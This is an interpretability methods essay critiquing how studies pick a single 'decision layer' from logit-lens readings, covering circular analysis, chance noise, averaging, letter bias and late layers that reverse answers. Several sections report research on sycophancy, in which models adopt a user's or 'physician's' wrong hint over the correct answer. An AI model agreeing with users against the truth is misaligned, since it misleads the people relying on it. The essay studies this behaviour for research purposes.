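Even if a lens decodes every layer faithfully, the rule used to choose a single layer from its readings can select one where nothing important happened. Some errors come from how researchers group questions, some from small samples, and some from what the later layers do.

### A fall that has to happen

The Hard Decision Layer (HDL) rule looks for the largest fall in the average option rank of the model's final answer. At the last layer that rank is 1 by definition. If the labels start in no particular order, the average starts near 2.5, so the falls across all $L$ layers have to add up to about 1.5:

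$$\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\big[\bar r_{\ell-1} - \bar r_\ell\big] = \bar r_0 - \bar r_L \approx 2.5 - 1$$

If this change were spread evenly over 32 layers, it would be 0.047 per layer, and the rule would still return a layer. Finding one in all four models in the HDL study is therefore not a discovery. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal also plot the labels that end up second, third and fourth. Those lines must likewise reach 2, 3 and 4 at the last layer, because the labels are defined by their final rank.

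Statisticians call this circular analysis, or double dipping. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* describes neuroscientists who find no overall change in a set of neurons and then split them by their initial activity. The neurons that started low then seem to become more active, because some of them were low only by chance. The HDL study sorts the labels by their last reading instead of their first, so the trend this creates leads towards the end of the network.

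The size and position of the largest fall are not built in. A simple model of random drift, which is not from the paper, gives something to compare them with. Suppose there are two labels and each layer adds an independent, normally distributed amount to the gap between them. After $\ell$ of $L$ layers, the eventual winner is still behind with probability

$$\frac{1}{\pi}\arccos\sqrt{\ell/L}$$

With two labels and 32 layers, drift alone lowers the winner's average rank from 1.5 at the start to 1.44 after one layer, 1.25 halfway and 1.06 just before the end. With four labels, the largest falls are about 0.2 at the first layer and 0.1 at the last, out of a total of 1.5. Drift alone therefore tends to put the HDL at one end of the network. Qwen3 4B's fall on CommonsenseQA, from 2.42 to 1.01 at layer 25 of 36, is much larger and happens away from either end.

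A better safeguard is to follow an answer that the last layer did not define. The correct answer is the obvious choice, since nothing forces accuracy to rise. Qwen's accuracy on CommonsenseQA rose from 26% before the HDL to 87% at the HDL, and the grouping can't explain that increase. On questions that a model mostly gets wrong, a researcher could instead take the model's final answer from one version of the prompt and follow that same option in a second version that lists the options in a different order.

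### The largest of many chance falls

The HDL study used 100 questions per dataset. If the four labels were in random order at every layer, how large a fall would chance produce? The study does not answer this, but a rough estimate is easy to make. A random rank from 1 to 4 has a standard deviation of 1.12, so an average over 100 questions has a standard error of 0.11. The difference between two such averages has a standard error of 0.16. The rule then takes the largest of about 32 differences, and the largest of 32 normal draws is on average 2.07 standard deviations above the mean:

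$$2.07 \times \sqrt{2} \times \frac{1.12}{\sqrt{100}} \approx 0.33$$

Granite's fall on SuperGPQA, from 2.12 to 1.74, is only slightly larger than this. Across Granite's 40 layers, chance would produce a fall of at least 0.38 at some layer a bit more than a quarter of the time. Qwen's fall of 1.41 on CommonsenseQA is about nine standard errors.

The estimate treats the layers as independent, but each layer adds to the same stream, so a label's rank at one layer usually predicts its rank at the next. This makes chance differences between layers smaller. If the ranks at neighbouring layers had a correlation of 0.8, the largest chance fall would be about 0.15, and Granite's result would exceed that. Finding the actual correlation requires the ranks for each question, because it can't be worked out from the averages and standard deviations in the paper.

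Noise can also determine which of two real falls appears larger. On SuperGPQA, Llama 3.1 8B's HDL was layer 23, where the average rank fell by 0.53, while on the other datasets it was layer 18. Suppose the fall at layer 18 on SuperGPQA was 0.45 (an invented figure). Another 100 questions could easily have put layer 18 ahead, and the study would have reported no exception. When the researchers fine-tuned the model on SuperGPQA, the HDL moved to layer 18, which may only be a switch between two falls of similar size.

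A bootstrap shows how often this would happen. The researcher draws 100 questions from the original 100 with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all, applies the rule again, and repeats this many times. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) recommends at least 100 such resamples for studies that look for circuits, the sets of components that carry out a task. As a "preliminary guideline", it suggests calling a circuit stable if the average overlap between resamples is above 0.8, where overlap is the number of shared components divided by the number found in either resample. For a rule that picks one layer, the overlap is 1 when two resamples agree and 0 when they don't, so a layer would have to win in about 89% of the resamples to meet that standard. However, the guideline is meant for circuits, which are more complicated than a single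 layer.

A layer can be stable under resampling and still reflect nothing about the individual questions, so the bootstrap needs a baseline. Researchers can shuffle the data in two ways to get different baselines. In the first, they pair each question's readings with the final answer to another question. Any fall that remains must come from letters that are popular across the whole set. In the second, they put the layer-to-layer changes in the four labels' logits in random order, separately for each question, and add them up again. Each question keeps its final answer, but the changes no longer tend to happen at particular layers. If the fall is much larger in the real data than after this second shuffle, the questions do tend to change at the same depth.

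### One average for questions that settle at different layers

The following table gives the option rank of the final answer for six invented questions.

| | Layer 14 | Layer 15 | Layer 16 | Layer 17 | Layer 18 | Layer 19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Question 2 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Question 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Question 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
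| Question 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Question 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Average | 2.50 | 2.33 | 2.00 | 1.33 | 1.17 | 1.00 |

The average rank falls most at layer 17, so that layer is the HDL, but none of the six questions settles there. Questions 5 and 6 already have their answer in first place at layer 14, questions 1 and 2 settle at layers 15 and 16, and questions 3 and 4 settle after layer 17. The drop at layer 17 comes from two answers climbing from fourth place to second, which lowers the average as much as four answers moving from second to first would.

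Averaging is more misleading when the average changes gradually. If a hundred questions each switch abruptly, at layers spread evenly from 11 to 30, their average still changes smoothly. But an average can drop almost all the way at one layer only if most of the questions change there. Averaging therefore can't have produced Qwen's result at layer 25, but it may well have shaped the results for Llama, Mistral and Granite, whose average ranks were still between 1.3 and 2.0 at their HDLs.

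The remedy is to find the settling layer for each question and look at the whole distribution of these layers. Kim and colleagues did this with the tuned lens, comparing only the labels, and plotted the percentage of questions that settled at each layer. But the plots pool all 11 datasets, so a peak could come from a few of the larger ones.

A single benchmark may mix questions on which models start to favour an answer at different layers. *LogitTrace* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compared competition mathematics problems that a model had probably seen in training with problems published after its release. It counted a problem as seen if the model could complete its text word for word. The study used a form of the logit lens to track the probabilities of the ten digits at the position where the answer begins, in four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. On average, the models favoured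 particular digits at earlier layers on the problems they had probably seen.

The two groups of problems come from different sources and may differ in difficulty, which could also affect the depth. A second experiment partly addresses this. He et al. trained a classifier to recognise the "seen" pattern, then fine-tuned a model on problems it had not seen. The classifier flagged 2.2% of these problems before fine-tuning and up to 45.1% of the same problems afterwards. Neither experiment used multiple-choice labels, but if the effect carries over, a benchmark that is partly in the training data would have two typical settling layers, and the HDL would depend on the proportion of familiar questions in the sample.

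### A clear winner among improbable labels

Comparing only A, B, C and D always puts one of them first. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026), which studies how models come to agree with a suggestion in the prompt, states that ranking the letters alone assumes the model would answer with a letter at all. That assumption is usually false at a middle layer, where the lens often ranks ordinary words first.

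Rescaling the label scores can make things worse. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, studied sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's opinion even when it is wrong. They put a sentence like "I believe the right answer is B" before MMLU questions, always with a wrong letter, and seven models agreed with it 63.7% of the time on average. To find the layer where this happens, they gave each label $x$ a "decision score" at every layer:

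$$DS(x) = \frac{s_x - s_{\min}}{s_{\max} - s_{\min}}$$

The top label always scores 1 and the bottom label 0, ignoring a tiny constant that the published formula adds to the denominator. Logits of 2.00, 2.01, 2.02 and 2.03 therefore get the same scores as logits of 2, 5, 8 and 11, so the scores don't distinguish a negligible lead from a decisive one.

In Llama 3.1 8B, the decision scores with and without the opinion diverged at around layers 16 to 19. The researchers also measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two runs' distributions over the whole vocabulary, and it peaked later, at around layer 23. They conclude that sycophancy has two stages, first a shift in preference and then a deeper change in the representation. There is a simpler explanation. Suppose the runs differ only in how they divide the option mass $M$ among the labels. Then the full divergence is

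$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = M \cdot D_{\mathrm{KL}}^{\text{labels}}$$

Suppose one run gives 70% of the option mass to the correct label and 10% to each of the others, and a second run swaps the shares of the correct label and the user's choice. The divergence among the labels is then 1.17. The full divergence is 0.01 at an option mass of 0.01 and 1.05 at an option mass of 0.9, even though the preference among the labels is the same. So the later peak may only mark the layers where the labels overtake ordinary words. In the closely related Llama 3 8B, this happens at about layer 22, according to Singh and colleagues' readings. Plotting the option mass next to the divergence would show whether a second stage is needed.

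*Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) uses a safeguard of this kind when adding vectors to a model's internal state to make it more or less sycophantic. It accepts a result only if the answers keep at least half the probability they had without the added vector. A similar rule for the lens could accept a layer only if its option mass is at least half the final layer's. In the five-token example from earlier, this would rule out layer 18, where B first leads the other labels but the option mass is only 0.32, and accept layer 24. In a real vocabulary, a low option mass does not prove that the label order is noise, so the rule would work better as a warning than as grounds for exclusion.

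A fixed preference for one letter can also imitate a decision. Suppose a layer puts A first on every question and leaves the other three labels in random order, so that each of them has an average rank of 3. If the model finally answers A on a share $a$ of the questions, the average rank of the final answer at that layer is

$$\bar r = a + 3(1 - a) = 3 - 2a$$

If final answers are spread evenly, the average rank is 2.5, as it should be. But if the model answers A 60% of the time, the average falls to 1.8 at the layer where the preference appears, even if that layer adds no information about the question. This fall of 0.7 is larger than five of the eight falls that the HDL study reports for Mistral and Granite. On the easier datasets, both models' accuracy also jumped at the HDL, which a letter preference can't produce. On SuperGPQA, accuracy rose by only six points for Mistral and nine for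 Granite, and a preference could account for much of the change in rank.

Strong preferences do occur in larger models. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) reports a 93% bias towards option A in Gemma 2 27B on questions with two options, and counters it by asking each of 300 questions in both orders. With four options, rotating the texts through the letters takes four versions of each question. If the logit is the sum of a part $c$ that depends on the text $t$ and a part $b$ that depends on the letter $o$,

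$$s_\ell(o, t) = c_\ell(t) + b_\ell(o)$$

then averaging each text's logit over the four letters leaves $c_\ell(t)$ plus a constant that is the same for every text. A preference for the first line disappears in the same way, since in these versions the letter and the line always go together. The averaging removes only additive preferences. It fails, for example, if a model favours A more strongly when it doesn't know the answer.

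### One stray token, or four helpful examples

The rule that Gupta and colleagues use has the opposite sensitivity. It requires the labels to fill all the top places, so a single other token can delay it. In one sentiment example from Llama 3 8B, " positive" was the top token from layer 19 onwards (counting from zero). In layers 24 to 26, the second token was "positive" without the leading space, which is the same answer. "Neutral" was then second for two layers. " negative" reached second place only at layer 29, so the rule named that layer, ten layers after " positive" became the top token.

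This may happen more often when a model strongly favours one answer. Suppose B has a logit of 10, " B" has 7, and A, C and D have 6, 5.5 and 5 (invented numbers). B is clearly the top answer, but the second-ranked token is a variant of B, so the condition is not met. If " B" stays in second place until the end, the rule returns no layer. The HDL rule avoids this problem by ignoring every token except the labels. However, as Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal acknowledge, an intermediate layer might favour "b" or "second" over "B", and the ranks they use would not show this.

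Merging the variants of each label before ranking removes part of the delay. Relaxing the condition, for instance by requiring the four labels to be among the top six or eight tokens, helps test whether stray tokens cause the rest. If the chosen layer hardly changes, stray tokens aren't the cause. If it changes by ten layers, the strict condition was mostly measuring when the weakest label overtook some unrelated token.

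The same rule can also give a layer that is too early, because the four worked examples in Gupta and colleagues' prompts make an answer letter likely whatever the question is. The examples can also make one label score highest for reasons unrelated to the question. In 2021, Zhao and colleagues found that models tend to favour the label that is most common in the examples and the label of the last example. They measured this bias by replacing the question with an empty one such as "N/A", and correcting for it raised accuracy by up to 30 percentage points.

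Replacing the question with "N/A" would also test the transition rule well. If the labels fill the top places at layer 14 for both a real question and "N/A", that layer is where the model recognizes the format. Running the real questions without examples would show how much earlier the rule detects a transition when the prompt includes examples.

### When later layers reverse the answer

All these rules assume that the model approaches its final answer and then stays with it. Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, found a setting in which the middle layers were right more often than the final one. They gave 11 models, from GPT-2 XL to Llama 2 7B, up to 40 worked examples of tasks such as classifying film reviews or news topics. The labels were all correct in some prompts and systematically wrong in others, for example with the labels for positive and negative reviews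 swapped.

A model's scores can lean towards one label regardless of the text, and calibrated accuracy adjusts for this. In a task with two labels, it counts an answer as correct if the right label's probability is above that label's median over the dataset. Applying this correction at each layer also removes most of a fixed preference for one label at that layer.

In the early layers, accuracy was about the same with correct and incorrect examples. The two curves then separated, which in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, happened between layers 13 and 14 on all but two datasets. After that point, the correct examples kept raising accuracy while the incorrect ones lowered it. Halawi and colleagues then removed the late layers, or only parts of them. The table gives average accuracy on 14 datasets, with standard errors of about 1.5 points.

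| Model | Examples | Full model | Without late layers | Without late attention heads | Without late MLPs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | Incorrect | 37.4% | 47.7% | 47.6% | 38.0% |
| GPT-J | Correct | 65.5% | 64.0% | 64.5% | 65.8% |
| GPT-2 XL | Incorrect | 42.0% | 44.6% | 46.1% | 42.9% |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | Incorrect | 45.2% | 46.1% | 44.4% | 44.8% |

In GPT-J, the late attention heads account for nearly all of the damage. Some of these heads attend to the wrong labels in earlier examples and copy those labels. Removing five such heads closed 38.9% of the gap between correct and incorrect examples. GPT-2 XL gained less, 2.6 points without the late layers and 4.1 without the late attention heads. In GPT-NeoX, every change was smaller than the standard error.

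When GPT-J ends on a wrong label that it copied from the examples, a rule that follows only the final answer would miss that the correct label was ahead in earlier layers. The HDL is the layer at which the copied label rises, and the saturation rule can only identify a layer after the copied label has overtaken the correct one. Tracking the correct answer and the final answer separately would show the correct label's earlier lead.

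A wrong label can also win without ever overtaking the right one. *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy* (2026) gave models a wrong hint attributed to a board-certified physician and defined the "peak layer" as the first layer from which the hinted letter stays at least 0.05 ahead of the correct one in probability. This was layer 17 in Llama 3.1 8B, 28 in Gemma 2 9B and 29 in Qwen3 8B. The margin and the requirement that it last keep momentary ties from counting. In Gemma, the correct letter's probability collapsed at the peak layer, as expected in a reversal. In Llama 3.1 8B, however, Wang and colleagues found that the correct answer never became strongly preferred when the prompt contained a wrong opinion. They say that the opinion prevents the preference from forming, though they also describe the result as an "override" of what the model has learned. The peak layer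 would not distinguish between the two cases, because it marks only where the hinted letter takes the lead.

The evidence for late suppression in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (Datta, Marreddy and colleagues, 2026) is harder to interpret. The researchers asked models with 2 to 9 billion parameters how many times a letter occurs in a word. The correct answer was always 1, 2 or 3, and most models did little better than guessing, but linear probes could read the right count from the word's last token with more than 80% accuracy at most layers. For about 100 questions that each model got wrong, the researchers used the logit lens to measure how far the probability of the model's answer exceeded that of the correct one. The final layer raised the probability of the favoured wrong answer by about 30% in Qwen 2.5 3B, which nearly always answers 1, and by about 7% in Llama 3.2 3B. The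 results varied widely between questions.

Because Datta and colleagues selected wrong answers, the gap had to be positive at the last layer, which is the built-in trend again. The gap can also widen without any suppression. For example, if two counts differ by one logit, their probabilities are 0.73 and 0.27, a gap of 0.46. If the final layer doubles every logit, the probabilities become 0.88 and 0.12, a gap of 0.76, but their order doesn't change. Showing a reversal would require the correct count to be ahead at an earlier layer. Activation patching gives some independent support for suppression, since one attention head in Qwen's last layer consistently worked against the correct count, with an effect of 10% to 15%. Datta and colleagues acknowledge that patching is less precise here.

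Llama 3.1 8B may show a reversal on SuperGPQA, a multiple-choice task. Its accuracy was 41% at the HDL and 32% at the end, if the first figure refers to that single layer. The average and standard deviation of the ranks imply that the final answer ranked first on 60 to 69 of the 100 questions at layer 23. On the other 31 to 40, the model favored a different label at that layer and dropped it later. Whether these changes really hurt accuracy depends on how many went from right to wrong and how many from wrong to right. Nine changes from right to wrong and none from wrong to right would be very unlikely by chance, but 20 and 11 would give the same nine-point loss and be unremarkable.

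### A procedure for checking a decision layer

None of these studies applied every check. A researcher who wants to claim that a model decides at, say, layer 18 could proceed as follows.

1. She settles the rule, the lens and the token variants of each label in advance, and asks each question with the texts rotated through the letters. If the same text wins under every letter, the model is responding to the content. If the same letter wins every time, the layer marks a letter preference.

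2. She finds the settling layer of each question and reports the distribution, along with the share of questions that settle within a layer or two of the proposed one. This establishes whether a single number is a fair description at all.

3. She resamples the questions and compares the result with the shuffled baselines. The resampling shows whether other questions of the same kind would give the same layer, and the baselines show whether the change is more concentrated than drift or popular letters would make it.

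4. She plots the option mass and the accuracy at every layer. The option mass shows whether the model could write a letter at that depth or only ranks letters that it would not yet produce. The accuracy exposes a correct answer that later layers abandon.

5. She patches the vector at the answer position, one layer at a time, between prompts with different correct letters. If patches at layer 18 and above carry the answer over and earlier ones don't, the vector at the answer position determines the output from layer 18 on. If patches already work at layer 14, the lens was late. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) found such an offset by this method. A user's opinion reached the last token before any answer was visible to the logit lens.

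6. She stops the model at layer 18 on a new set of questions. Scoring only the labels would add little, because a logit-lens reading is already the output of a model that stops there. It is more informative to let the shortened model write its top token from the whole vocabulary and compare its accuracy with the full model's. If accuracy holds up, the later layers are dispensable for this prompt format. If it drops, removing only the late attention heads or only the late MLPs, as Halawi and colleagues did, shows which of them the answer still depends on.
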